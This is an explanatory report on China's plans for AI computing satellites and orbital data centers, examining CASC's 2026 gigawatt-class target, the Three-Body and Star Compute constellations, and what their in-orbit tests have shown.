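# China's plan for AI data centers in orbit

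## What an AI data center in orbit is

China plans to put data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) into Earth orbit. In January 2026 the country's main space contractor said it would build "gigawatt-class" computing infrastructure there within five years, according to The Star's *China plans space‑based AI data centres, challenging Musk's SpaceX ambitions* (2026).

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Chinese groups already fly computing satellites, whose main payload is hardware that can run AI models, but these satellites run on kilowatts at most. The contractor behind the January statement is the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned company that builds most of China's rockets and many of its satellites. According to the law firm HFW, CASC also has the job of bringing commercial space firms into the state's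 plans. Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute in Hangzhou backed by Zhejiang province, started the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a planned network of about 1,000 computing satellites. ADA Space, a commercial company in Chengdu also called GuoXing Aerospace, has its own program, Star Compute, for 2,800 computing satellites. The first twelve Star Compute satellites are also the first twelve of Three-Body.

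### What replaces the building

A data center on the ground is a building full of computer chips and the equipment that keeps them running. The grid supplies power day and night, and fans and chilled water carry off the heat. Cables connect the chips so closely that thousands of them can work as one machine, and workers on site replace parts that fail. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these conditions with those aboard a satellite and concludes that all of them change in orbit.

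A data center in orbit runs on solar panels instead of the grid, with batteries for when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow. Cooling is harder to replace. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and in a vacuum there is no air or water outside to carry it away. Pipes of fluid have to move the heat from the chips to radiators, which are panels that shed it as infrared light. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the cold of deep space among the advantages of orbit, since radiators use up no cooling water. But the cold helps less than one might expect, because radiation is almost the only way for heat to escape through a vacuum, which is also why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot.

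Cables can carry data within a satellite, and laser beams can carry it between satellites. The connection to the ground is much more limited. Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Tech to Space*, a study for the European Space Agency, put the typical download speed of a satellite in a common type of low orbit at tens to hundreds of megabits per second, and the satellite gets only a few minutes of contact each time it passes over a ground station. Lasers can carry more data to the ground, but clouds interrupt them.

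Operators have no real substitute for repair, though they can launch spare satellites and write software that saves its work and restarts after a fault. Li and colleagues also note that two satellites with identical processors are not interchangeable the way two servers in a rack are. One may be in shadow with a low battery, or still hot from its last job, while the other is free to work. Software that assigns tasks on the ground can mostly ignore such conditions.

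### Low orbits and the line between day and night

The satellites fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, and circle the planet in roughly one and a half to two hours. Google's engineers chose low orbit for Project Suncatcher, the company's own study of AI computing in space, because launches cost less than those to higher orbits and signals reach the ground sooner (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*).

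The drawback is that satellites spend some of their time in Earth's shadow. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considers satellites that are in sunlight 60 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the orbit. A satellite needs batteries for the dark periods, and larger solar panels to recharge those batteries while also powering the chips.

Dawn-dusk orbits attract interest because they keep a satellite in sunlight almost all the time. Such an orbit is low, passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the ground below is always near sunrise or sunset. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and at the right tilt the pull of the bulge turns the orbit around exactly once a year, which keeps it aligned as the Earth moves around the Sun. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a panel in this orbit would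 receive up to eight times as much solar energy per year as the same panel at a middle latitude on the ground. They accept a longer signal delay to some places on Earth in return. The eight computing satellites that ADA Space launched in October 2026 are also meant for dawn-dusk orbits, according to *China's Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space* (蔺, 2026).

### Two things that go by the name of space computing

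Chinese officials and newspapers use the terms "space computing" and "space computing power" for two activities that have little in common apart from the hardware.

In-orbit processing is computing in space on data that satellites gathered, so that only the results have to be sent to Earth. An orbital data center is a group of satellites that sell general computing, including to users on Earth, as a data center on the ground does. Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) describes space computing as putting data processing, storage and analysis on satellites and space stations, which fits both equally well. The state broadcaster CCTV's explanation to viewers in November 2026, in 央视新闻's *太空算力成全球竞争新方向 我国“星云星座计划”亮相* (2026), doesn't separate them either. It gives two advantages, plentiful sunlight at a time when data centers on the ground are short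 of energy, and less data to send down. The first matters mainly if orbit is to take over work from the ground, and the second applies only to data that started out in space.

Specialists in China distinguish between "space data, computed in space" and "ground data, computed in space". 人民日报's *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, uses both phrases. In it, He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes a progression from the first to the second, and eventually to a stage at which most of the computing happens in space. That progression is not certain, because being good at in-orbit processing does not by itself make an orbital data center worth building.

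This is because, in Turyshev's analysis, in-orbit processing benefits from having the computer next to the camera, which reduces the data sent over the narrow link to the ground. A satellite that computes for people on Earth lacks this advantage and has to compete directly with ordinary data centers. To do so, it must be light for the power it delivers, work within the available communication links, stay busy, and last long enough to repay its launch, all at once. Turyshev also allows for an intermediate case, in which a communications constellation does some computing as a sideline and its main business pays for most of the satellite.

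### Three cases

In-orbit processing lets a satellite analyse its own images and send down only the result. A satellite that spots a flood, for example, can send coordinates and an outline of the water instead of the very large raw images, which saves time and nearly all the transmission. Wang Shangguang of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told People's Daily that work which used to take hours now takes minutes on his group's satellites. On 12 November 2025, the Three-Body satellites detected a fire in northwest China during routine photography and marked the burning points and the spread of the smoke, according to the China Youth Daily report *三体计算星座* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, three of the satellites worked together to map frozen-over water, sharing data before one model produced the result.

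ADA Space has also used satellites to answer chatbot questions from Earth. It sent Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, up to its satellites, then transmitted questions from the ground and had the answers back within two minutes, according to China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026). Because the questions came from Earth and the answers were sent back there, this is the work of an orbital data center, though a very small one. It was a useful test of whether such a model can run in orbit. As a service it has no advantage yet, since a server on the ground could have replied in seconds without any transmission to or from orbit.

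In the third case, a cluster of satellites trains a model. Training sets an AI model's internal numbers from data, while inference runs the finished model to answer a request, as in the flood and chatbot cases. Training a large model demands more of the connections between chips, because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that each of Google's chips on the ground exchanges data at hundreds of gigabits per second, whereas a laser link on the market today carries 1 to 100 gigabits per second for a whole satellite. To close this gap, they propose flying the satellites very close together. In their example, 81 satellites fly within a circle of 1 km radius, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart.

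Such a cluster is usually an orbital data center. If a company on Earth sends up a large body of text to have a language model trained on it, the satellites' operator is selling general computing. If the cluster trains a model on pictures it took itself, in order to recognize floods better, it is closer to in-orbit processing. The hardware could be identical in both cases, so the distinction depends on where the data came from and who wanted the result.

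Training models for customers on Earth may also be a reasonable use of orbit. Turyshev compares jobs by how much data must pass between ground and space for each unit of energy the chips use. A long training run needs little if the operator has loaded the data beforehand, while an interactive service needs a working link every time somebody types. ADA Space plans 2,400 Star Compute satellites for inference and 400 for training, and the October satellites are to make a first attempt at training in orbit, according to Deng (2026), in *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*.

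### How to read the Chinese plans

Assessing the Chinese plans, and the evidence for them, requires distinguishing in-orbit processing from an orbital data center. Zhejiang Lab's case for Three-Body is based on in-orbit processing. Li Chao, the project's chief engineer, says in China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) that less than 10 percent of the data from most satellites can be used effectively, because ground stations cannot receive it all. Ling (2026), in *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit*, writes that China hopes to process satellite data at its source, while the American company SpaceX wants to use orbit to ease the limits on data centers on Earth.

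That contrast holds for Three-Body but not for every Chinese project. Xingshu, the network Ling describes, would process satellite images and also rent out computing by the hour. Deng reports that ADA Space wants to serve applications on the ground as well as process data from space. According to The Star, CASC's January statement also described processing data from Earth in space.

The size of CASC's target, a gigawatt, also suggests that the data centers would do work sent from Earth. Li Chao expects more than 3,000 imaging satellites in orbit by 2032, producing about 300 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and estimates that processing all of it would take roughly 100,000 servers on the ground. A gigawatt would give each of those servers 10 kilowatts. Servers packed with AI chips draw that much, but ordinary ones draw far less. So a gigawatt in orbit could probably process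 every image the world's satellites take and leave power to spare, and the obvious use for that power is work from Earth. The fire in northwest China is a useful example, but it is little evidence of whether that work would come.

### Watts and POPS

Reports on these projects measure size partly by electrical power, the rate at which a machine uses energy, in watts. The figure depends on which equipment it covers. Turyshev separates the power that reaches the chips, memory and switches from the total that the satellite must generate, which also supplies pumps, radios and steering.

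One POPS (peta operations per second) is 10^15 simple calculations a second. Chinese sources often use a smaller unit, TOPS (trillion operations per second), and 1,000 TOPS make one POPS. The first twelve Three-Body satellites have a combined computing capacity of 5 POPS.

Converting between power and computing speed requires knowing the chip's efficiency. Computing speed is power multiplied by the number of operations the chip performs per joule, which varies widely between designs. Chenguang-1, a test satellite that a Beijing institute has had in orbit since July 2026, is a rare case with both figures public. 张 (2026), in *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展，稳步推进“算力上天”*, reports a peak power of 6 kilowatts for the whole satellite and a computing speed of 25,000 TOPS, or 25 POPS. That is about 4 trillion operations per joule. At the same ratio, a gigawatt would give about 4 million POPS, but a chip half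 as efficient would give 2 million from the same panels.

Even two figures in POPS may not be comparable. Chenguang-1's 25 POPS is five times the figure for all twelve Three-Body satellites together, but it counts operations on INT4 numbers, according to 东方财富网's *算力上天再进一步！北京太空数据中心开放“在轨算力”* (2026). INT4 is a whole-number format with only sixteen possible values, and a chip can process many more of these numbers per second than more precise ones. China Daily gives the Three-Body figure in operations on floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and usually take more work to process. The actual difference in computing power depends on details of the chips.

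Both figures are also maximums. Li and colleagues studied measurements from BUPT-1, a small satellite of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and found that heat and available energy limited how much computing it could do, regardless of its processors' rated speed.

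## What CASC announced in January 2026 and how binding it is

At an industry conference in Shanghai on 29 January 2026, CASC stated its target in watts and gave no figure for computing speed. According to Chinascope's *China Unveils “Space+” Future Industry Plans Under the 15th Five-Year Plan*, two state bodies guided the event. They were the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises the companies that the central government owns, including CASC, and the China National Space Administration, the country's civil space agency.

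The conference was for the "industry chain" of commercial spacecraft, which in Chinese policy means every company from parts suppliers to satellite service providers. CASC is the "chain leader". HFW's *China’s space economy finds its centre of gravity* compares the arrangement to how China developed high-speed rail and electric cars, where the state steered mergers, opened the market in a controlled way and drew private firms into national infrastructure. A chain leader can therefore influence other companies' plans, but HFW does not mention any power to order them to build something or any money to pay them for it.

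According to Xinhua's Chinese report on the conference, *我国将布局更多“太空+”未来产业* (2026), CASC will carry out five major projects between 2026 and 2030. One is to cultivate future industries in four fields that CASC calls "Space+": digital infrastructure, resources, traffic management and tourism. The gigawatt therefore belongs to one field within one of five projects. A Reuters report carried by CTV News led with space tourism and covered the gigawatt in half a sentence.

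CASC said it would build data centers in orbit, with no study or test phase first, but it was more cautious about the other three fields. For asteroid mining, it promised a feasibility study of a program called Tiangong Kaiwu, along with test facilities and work on the main technologies. For space traffic management, it promised research on tracking and removing debris, which it hopes will give China more influence over international rules. For tourism, it described test flights, then regular suborbital trips, which reach space but not orbit, and a gradual move to orbital ones.

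### The computing passage, phrase by phrase

The passage on computing is a single Chinese sentence that begins with a promise to build "gigawatt-class space digital-intelligence infrastructure", in Reuters' translation. The Chinese suffix 级 means class or level, so the phrase gives an order of magnitude, and a 700-megawatt system could plausibly qualify. CASC did not explain whether the gigawatt refers to the power that reaches the chips or the full output of the solar panels, or whether it describes one facility or the total across many satellites.

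"Digital-intelligence" translates 数智, which combines the words for digital and intelligent. Chinese officials apply the term to many things, including transport networks and waterworks. Xinhua's account does not use the usual Chinese terms for "data center" or "artificial intelligence". Reuters used both terms in English, which was a reasonable interpretation given the rest of the sentence, but more specific than what CASC said.

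The next item is a new architecture that unites "cloud, edge and terminal". The cloud is a large shared pool of computers, the edge is smaller computers close to where data is produced, and terminals are devices such as cameras or phones. In orbit, large computing satellites could serve as the cloud, processors aboard imaging satellites as the edge, and sensors and users' devices as the terminals. CASC did not specify any such division, and the phrase is standard in Chinese digital policy.

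The sentence then mentions the "deep integration" of computing power, storage and transmission, which is close to a definition of the whole field. In a Xinhua article, Li Jie of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes space computing as infrastructure that combines the same three things by putting computers, data storage and fast data links in orbit (周, 2026). The phrase does at least imply that the satellites would store and transmit data, which requires more than a fast chip on each one.

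CASC ends the sentence with three uses: space data computed in space, ground data computed in space, and computing shared between space and ground. The first is in-orbit processing and the second is what an orbital data center does, so CASC committed itself to both, but it did not say how much of the gigawatt would go to each.

English-language coverage makes this easy to miss. The state broadcaster CGTN mentioned space-based data processing and collaboration between Earth and space but left out ground data, so its readers could think that CASC wanted better imaging satellites. SpaceNews' *China eyes space resources, space tourism and on-orbit digital infrastructure* also left out ground data. Reuters mentioned only the processing of data from Earth, so its readers would expect a competitor to data centers on the ground.

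### The December document

CASC had put forward the idea in a December 2025 policy document. According to the Reuters report in The Star, the document proposed moving energy-intensive AI work into orbit, using "gigawatt-class" solar-powered hubs to create an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

The Reuters report is the main source for the belief that CASC has promised a finished system by 2030, but it is weak evidence. Reuters quoted the terms "gigawatt-class" and "Space Cloud" but paraphrased the date. The same English paraphrase could describe a plan to begin creating a Space Cloud before 2030 or a plan to complete one by then.

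Retellings of the Reuters report also differ in content. Developing Telecoms wrote that the hubs would supply energy for AI processing, which leaves open where the processing would happen. It also wrote that AI would be a core pillar of the coming Five-Year Plan and that solar power from space fits in with it. The Star described the pillar as the combination of space-based solar power and AI computing.

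That last claim was a prediction about a national plan that the legislature had not yet approved, so it can be compared with the result.

### What the Five-Year Plan contains

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the Shanghai conference. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes it as a high-level document that sets priorities and informs other policies on industry, technology and trade. FPRI's *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains that it is officially called an "Outline" because ministries and other bodies write more detailed plans under it.

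The adopted text of *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026) does not make the combination of space-based solar power and AI computing a priority in its chapters on industry and infrastructure, where one would expect to find it. The industry chapter lists aerospace among the emerging industries that the state wants to expand. It also names future industries that should become new sources of growth: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, robots with AI, and 6G mobile networks. Space computing is not among them, although CASC put it in a project for future industries. The infrastructure chapter calls for faster deployment of low-orbit satellite internet.

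The chapter on computing covers clusters of data centers at national hubs and placing computing where clean electricity is available. It does not mention orbit. Even for very large AI computing clusters, which companies already know how to build on the ground, the only commitment is to study their construction.

The closest passages are in the boxes of projects that accompany the chapters of the *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), the version from early March. In the box on new industries, the entry on commercial space calls for work on high-power energy systems, general-purpose onboard computers, lighter rocket structures and reusable rockets, and for mass production of satellites and rockets. The entry on satellite internet describes a future service that merges communication, navigation, sensing and computing.

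An orbital data center would need nearly everything in the commercial space entry, but so would a large communications network. The draft ties computing to satellite internet, not to AI data centers. CGTN's *China maps out ambitious space plans in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the onboard computer as a universal "smart brain" that would spare companies from designing custom chips for each satellite. The purpose there is to make satellites cheaper in general. These passages are good evidence that the state will support the technology CASC needs, but not that it has adopted CASC's target.

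The draft also sets firm targets for power, calling for about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in operation and at least 100 gigawatts of grid-connected offshore wind. "Gigawatt-class" comes with no similar condition for what counts, although a gigawatt would be only about one percent of either total.

The draft Five-Year Plan has twenty headline indicators, each marked "binding" or "expected". Governments are responsible for meeting the binding ones, while the expected ones are results the state hopes for, mostly from companies and markets. Eight are binding, including forest cover, grain production capacity and the fall in carbon emissions per unit of GDP. None of the twenty concerns space. Even if a later plan for the space industry included the gigawatt goal, the goal would not automatically be binding in the way the forest cover target is.

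### Other acts of government

The space agency has its own action plan for commercial space, which covers 2025 to 2027. Jiemian's *China's government work report; satellite internet; space race* dates the plan's release to November 2024, but the correct date is probably November 2025, because *中国商业航天万亿赛道“破茧”* (杨 and 王, 2025) reported in late April 2025 that the agency was still preparing it. If so, the plan came out before CASC's statement and was part of the policy CASC was responding to.

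HKU's *China targets 2027 milestone for its commercial space sector development* lists the main measures. The agency would let private firms use state test facilities and join national research programs, with a focus on reusable rockets and intelligent satellites. A national fund would invest "patient capital", money from investors who can wait years for a return. The plan also supports space tourism and the use of lunar resources, two fields close to those in CASC's program. These measures make it easier for companies to enter the industry but do not oblige any of them to build a computing network.

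Support from the central government grew in 2026. *China has declared the space industry a strategic "pivot industry"* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang, in his annual report to the legislature in March, encouraged state-owned companies to open up practical uses for new technology, and that the government had added space to its list of strategic industries. In April, Zhao Ce, an official of the industry ministry, said that space computing had strategic value and good prospects as an industry, 周 reports, but he gave no figures.

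The industry also gained coordinating bodies. A conference in Beijing in April founded a committee on space computing, and a second committee followed. *China is creating an institutional framework for a breakthrough in space computing* notes that their functions overlap and sees this as typical of Chinese industrial policy, in which different institutions handle different parts of an industry. An innovation center for space computing opened in Beijing in June, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). Such bodies can set standards and bring suppliers together, which matters for a project that would need thousands of compatible satellites, but they do not usually pay for the satellites.

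### How a company's statement became a national target

Xinhua's Chinese headline in January translates roughly as "Our country will lay out more 'Space+' future industries", and only the text below it names CASC. The Star also attributed the data center plan to China in its headline and first sentence, then introduced CASC in the second. DIGITIMES went further and presented the roadmap as part of China's Five-Year Plan, although the legislature had not yet adopted one.

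Other outlets merged the two CASC texts. VOI's *China's Orbital AI Data Center Challenges Elon Musk's Vision of Space Computing* describes CASC as building a gigawatt-class facility "targeted to be fully operational by 2030". This combines the January promise to build with the December date. The phrase "fully operational" is also stronger than either text as Reuters reported them. By September, "gigawatt" was being applied to Shanghai, in the headline of Yu (2026), *China's space-computing race moves beyond single satellites*, which referred to the city's "gigawatt-scale AI ambition".

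A target in the national plan would give ministries and provinces a reason to put it into their own plans and budgets. CASC has to weigh its own targets against everything else it has promised, and it can drop them without anyone having to amend a national document. Journalists understandably blur the line between CASC and China, because the state owns the company, two state bodies guided the conference, and CASC presented its projects as a way of carrying out national strategy.

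### What is missing, and what CASC can bring to it

The January statement contains no budget, number of satellites, orbit or dated milestones within the five years. It is also unclear who would build the system, because CASC mentioned leading companies all along the industry chain but named no manufacturer or operator. SpaceNews concluded that CASC had shown "broad strategic intent rather than confirmed funding and schedules", but added that the ideas fit the government's wider support for commercial space and AI.

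HFW takes the statement more seriously, calling the program a set of "2030 deliverables" to which CASC "commits". But its list of what CASC would achieve by 2030 describes the computing part as "enabling on-orbit data processing", which China's computing satellites already do, and doesn't mention a gigawatt. On HFW's account, then, CASC has made a firm commitment to a much smaller goal.

There are still good reasons to take the statement seriously. CASC builds most of China's rockets, so it can plan the satellites and their launches together, which few companies can do. SpaceNews reports that CASC also aims for reusable rockets that can lift 20 tons and 100 tons to low Earth orbit, and for new launch pads or sites at Jiuquan in the northwest, on the island of Hainan and on the east coast. And CASC made its promise at an event that SASAC guided. SASAC assesses the performance of the companies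 it supervises, so CASC's managers presumably want to show some progress by 2030.

However, China also needs those rockets for the two very large communications constellations it is building. CTV News reports that in late December 2025 Chinese organizations filed plans for about 200,000 satellites over 14 years with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and orbits. Computing satellites would have to compete with these for launches. When CASC made its statement, China had also not yet completed a successful test of a reusable rocket, which Reuters called the country's main bottleneck. CASC's control of rockets makes it a more credible builder than most, but that doesn't mean it has set aside launches for this project.

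### Three readings of "gigawatt-class"

Because CASC left so much open, people can mean quite different things when they say that China plans a gigawatt in orbit by 2030.

VOI presents the plan as a system to be **built by 2030**, which is also the most natural reading of Reuters' account of the December document. CASC and its partners would need to have satellites with a combined power of roughly a gigawatt in orbit and running jobs for users by the end of that year. The word "class" allows some latitude, so several hundred megawatts might be enough, but a few megawatts would not. Adding up the solar panels of every communications satellite that happens to carry a processor would not count either, because those satellites would not form the single architecture that CASC described. Universe Today's *Decoding China's New Space Philosophy* doubts that the gigawatt is technically feasible at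 all, and that doubt applies most strongly to this reading because it leaves the least time.

The Chinese wording of the January statement suggests that CASC's infrastructure is to be begun, but not necessarily finished, by 2030. CASC used the verb 建设, to build, rather than 建成, to complete. The draft Five-Year Plan uses both verbs in a single list of airports. It calls for completing the new airports at Dalian and Xiamen, building those at Guangzhou and Nantong, and advancing preparatory work at Chongqing and Sanya. By that standard, CASC's infrastructure, like the Guangzhou airport, could still be under construction when the period ends. The five-year period in Xinhua's account also applies to carrying out the five projects, and the computing passage has no deadline of its own.

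The verb is limited evidence, because a news report of a conference is not worded as carefully as a national plan, and "build" does not rule out finishing. Still, Chinese has an ordinary word for completing construction, and anyone who wanted to promise a finished gigawatt could have used it.

A fair test of whether the plan has "begun" would be whether it has a budget, a named operator, a final satellite design and a first production batch operating in orbit. A few experimental satellites should not count, because Chinese groups were already flying those when CASC made its statement.

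"Gigawatt-class" may describe the size CASC wants its system to reach eventually. CASC's emphasis on creating a new architecture fits this reading. So does the timetable of a separate project in Beijing, whose planners also describe its size in gigawatts. China Daily reports that they intend to test key technologies until 2027, reduce costs from 2028 to 2030, and build much larger facilities only between 2031 and 2035. Under this reading, CASC could meet its goal by 2030 by publishing a design that can grow to a gigawatt and successfully testing in orbit the parts that become harder with size, such as very large solar panels and radiators.

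Almost nothing could disprove this last reading before 2030, because even if CASC had launched only a few test satellites by then, it could still describe them as the first step toward a gigawatt-class system. Evidence to separate the "begun" reading from the "label" reading should appear earlier, since a company that means to start production before the end of 2030 has to choose a design, order parts and reserve rockets well in advance.

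## The Three-Body Computing Constellation and what it has done

Much of the public evidence on what Chinese computing satellites can do comes from organizations other than CASC. On 14 May 2025, a CASC Long March-2D rocket carried twelve satellites into orbit for Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space. ADA Space launched eight more in October 2026.

### The first twelve satellites

ADA Space built the satellite platforms (the structure, solar panels, batteries and steering). Zhejiang Lab led the mission and supplied the AI computers and the equipment that links the satellites to one another, as Zhao reports in *From Earth to orbit*. The twelve satellites follow one another in a single orbital plane, and their laser links carry up to 100 gigabits per second. As the Earth turns beneath that plane, any given place comes within the satellites' reach for a while about twice a day.

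Sources agree on a combined computing power of 5 POPS, but the figure for each satellite is less clear. China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* gives it as up to 744 TOPS, but twelve satellites at that speed would have almost 9 POPS. The constellation may use two generations of AI computer. ADA Space lists a 248-TOPS generation, followed by a 744-TOPS one, in the draft listing document it filed in May 2026 with HKEX, which runs the Hong Kong stock exchange. Eight satellites with the older computer and four with the newer one would have 4.96 POPS, though this split is only a guess. ADA Space also presents both generations as its own designs, which seems to conflict with Zhao's account of who supplied the computers.

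Zhao compares 5 POPS to some of the world's top supercomputers, "depending on the type of calculations involved". The type matters because supercomputer rankings use very precise 64-bit numbers. On the less precise numbers common in AI, one ground-based server full of recent AI chips is faster than all twelve satellites combined.

The largest AI model aboard at launch had eight billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025) describes the model as the constellation's brain, able to divide observation tasks among satellites and combine their data. According to the same article, two of the satellites carry X-ray detectors to catch gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant explosions. Electrical e-Library mentions only one satellite with a detector, built by Guangxi University and China's National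 Astronomical Observatories. Li Chao of Zhejiang Lab said that this work would be impossible without computing in orbit. Some computing in orbit is necessary because a burst can be over in seconds and other telescopes need the alert at once, but NASA's Swift telescope has detected bursts on board since 2004 with a far smaller computer.

The name refers to Newton's three-body problem, which asks how three masses move under one another's gravity. Liu Cixin's science fiction novel takes its title from the same problem, and many Chinese readers assumed the constellation was named after the book. Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, said the name stands for different organizations combining their strengths.

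Zhejiang Lab's long-term goal is 1,000 POPS, according to CGTN's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025). That is 200 times the computing power of the first twelve satellites. At the efficiency of the Beijing test satellite Chenguang-1, however, it would need only about 250 kilowatts of electricity, or one four-thousandth of a gigawatt.

### Two programs that share their first satellites

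Three-Body and Star Compute are separate programs. Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space have each announced a size, dates and purpose for its program. The same twelve satellites began both, which may be why news reports often treat them as one. China in Space describes the two organizations as working together toward 2,800 satellites, and Electrical e-Library calls Star Compute a collaboration between them.

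| | Three-Body | Star Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Zhejiang Lab | ADA Space |
| First satellites | Twelve, May 2025 | The same twelve |
| Next step | About 100 by 2027 | 100 by 2028, in the listing document |
| Later target | About 1,000 by 2032 | About 1,000 by 2030 |
| Full size | "Thousands" at launch, no date | 2,800 by 2035 |
| Computing goal | 1,000 POPS | 1.1 million petaflops |

Zhejiang Lab wants enough satellites to observe the Earth often. Li Chao told China Daily that a network of about 1,000 could revisit any point roughly every three minutes, and that adding more brings diminishing returns once coverage is sufficient. ADA Space wants to serve customers on the ground. In January 2026, its executive vice-president Wang Yabo presented Star Compute as a network for AI agents, including driverless vehicles and drones, according to Ma's *China firm outlines plan for space-based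 computing network for AI agents*. Xinhua's *China's Chengdu forges space computing hub amid national orbital push* (2026) reports that the company also plans to connect its satellites with more than 100 data centers on the ground.

ADA Space has been more cautious with investors than with journalists. Its executives speak of 1,000 satellites by 2030, and Deng reports that these are to enter commercial operation before that year begins. In its HKEX listing document, the company commits only to a plan for the first 100 by 2028. It has also softened its description of the larger goal. A 2025 version of the document, quoted by China in Space, described a network "consisting of 2,800 AI computing satellites". By May 2026, the company was saying that the network would grow "without reliance on a fixed deployment scale", with radio frequencies and orbits for up to 2,800. Investors can sue over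 false statements in a listing document, so the cautious version is probably the better guide to what ADA Space expects.

In February 2025, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved 60 satellites for ADA Space, far fewer than the company plans to build. ADA Space built its first twelve under this approval and will need another to finish the first 100. The company also reports approval from the International Telecommunication Union for 3,156 satellites, but the union doesn't decide whether a Chinese company may build them.

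### Processing images in orbit

Zhejiang Lab has published the most about in-orbit processing. The fire detection in northwest China and the map of frozen water come from this work. In February 2026, after almost nine months of tests, the lab reported that the satellites had formed a network and were running ten AI models, according to eHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). By July they were running 20. The lab is also testing crop monitoring and air pollution tracking.

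Engineers train each model on the ground and send it up by radio, and they can later replace it with a better one without changing the hardware. A single satellite can do most of this work alone. In its listing document, ADA Space describes an earlier type of satellite that discards cloudy pictures, compares new images with old ones and, when it detects a forest fire, sends down only the coordinates. The twelve satellites can also work together, as they did in the ice mapping test. Three-Body needs this cooperation if a single AI model is eventually to manage the whole network, as Li Chao hopes.

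The results so far are individual examples, so it is difficult to say how well the system works. Before relying on it for fire warnings, a forestry service would want to know how many fires the satellites missed, how often they raised false alarms and how long after the first smoke the warnings arrived. Zhejiang Lab's public accounts include none of these figures. The delay is especially important because twelve satellites in one orbital plane can photograph a given forest only a few times a day at best. If a fire starts just after they pass, the warning could come half a day late, and saving an hour of processing would make little difference. More satellites in more planes would fix this, so the case for a larger Three-Body network is fairly strong even if nobody on the ground ever rents its computers.

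### Qwen3 in orbit

ADA Space ran its chatbot test with Qwen3 in November 2025, six months after the satellites reached orbit, and answers came back to the ground within two minutes. The test shows that an operator can load a general-purpose model onto a satellite long after launch and get answers from it, which is useful because language models become outdated much faster than satellites wear out. According to China Daily, Wang Yabo called it the world's first deployment of a general-purpose large model to an operational satellite constellation. That claim is limited to operational constellations, and the American company Starcloud had launched a single satellite with Nvidia chips that same month.

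The two minutes are hard to interpret. They include radio transmission in both directions as well as computing, and China Daily does not give the length of the questions, how many the satellites could handle at once, or the size of the model. Alibaba publishes Qwen3 in versions from under one billion to 235 billion parameters, and the smallest run on a phone. A question also has to wait until a satellite is in range of a ground station. With all twelve satellites in one plane, a user in Chengdu could expect good service for part of the morning and part of the evening, but none in between unless a ground station elsewhere relayed the question.

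### Two robots on the ground

In March 2026, ADA Space and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used the satellites to direct a humanoid robot and a four-legged one. A person spoke a command to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks). The satellites received the command, ran a model to work out what the robots should do, and sent the decisions down. Engineers had fitted the robots with stronger antennas to receive the signal directly, according to China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit* (2026).

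In April, ADA Space announced that the system had passed 19 technical tests run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Deng doesn't say what the tests covered, so the result mostly indicates that the system worked more than once when outsiders tested it.

"Control" here means that the satellites chose tasks for the robots. A walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, and it almost certainly did that with its own computer, since even a short delay on the way to orbit and back would make it fall. The reports don't include the delay, the failure rate or a comparison with the same robots directed by a server on the ground.

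ADA Space argues that the arrangement would let a robot get instructions where there is no mobile network, for example after an earthquake. The robot would need a satellite to communicate there, but the satellite could relay the command to a data center on the ground and send back the answer, as communications satellites already do for phone calls and internet traffic. The robot could also run a small model itself. Computing in orbit would be better than both options only if the relay were too slow or unavailable and the task were too hard for the robot's own chip. Such cases may exist, but the March trial did not test one.

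### The eight satellites of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 a Zhuque-2E rocket from the private company LandSpace carried eight more of ADA Space's satellites into orbit. Deng describes them as the first batch of Star Compute's second group. It is unclear whether they also belong to Three-Body. China in Space wrote in March that the second group would expand Three-Body, but ADA Space presents the satellites only as part of its own program. If they belong only to that program, Zhejiang Lab's constellation still has twelve satellites.

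ADA Space planned three main experiments: training AI models in orbit, exchanging data among the satellites by laser, and cooling a 10-kilowatt-class computer with a liquid loop. The loop's radiators have to unfold after launch because they would not fit inside the rocket at full size.

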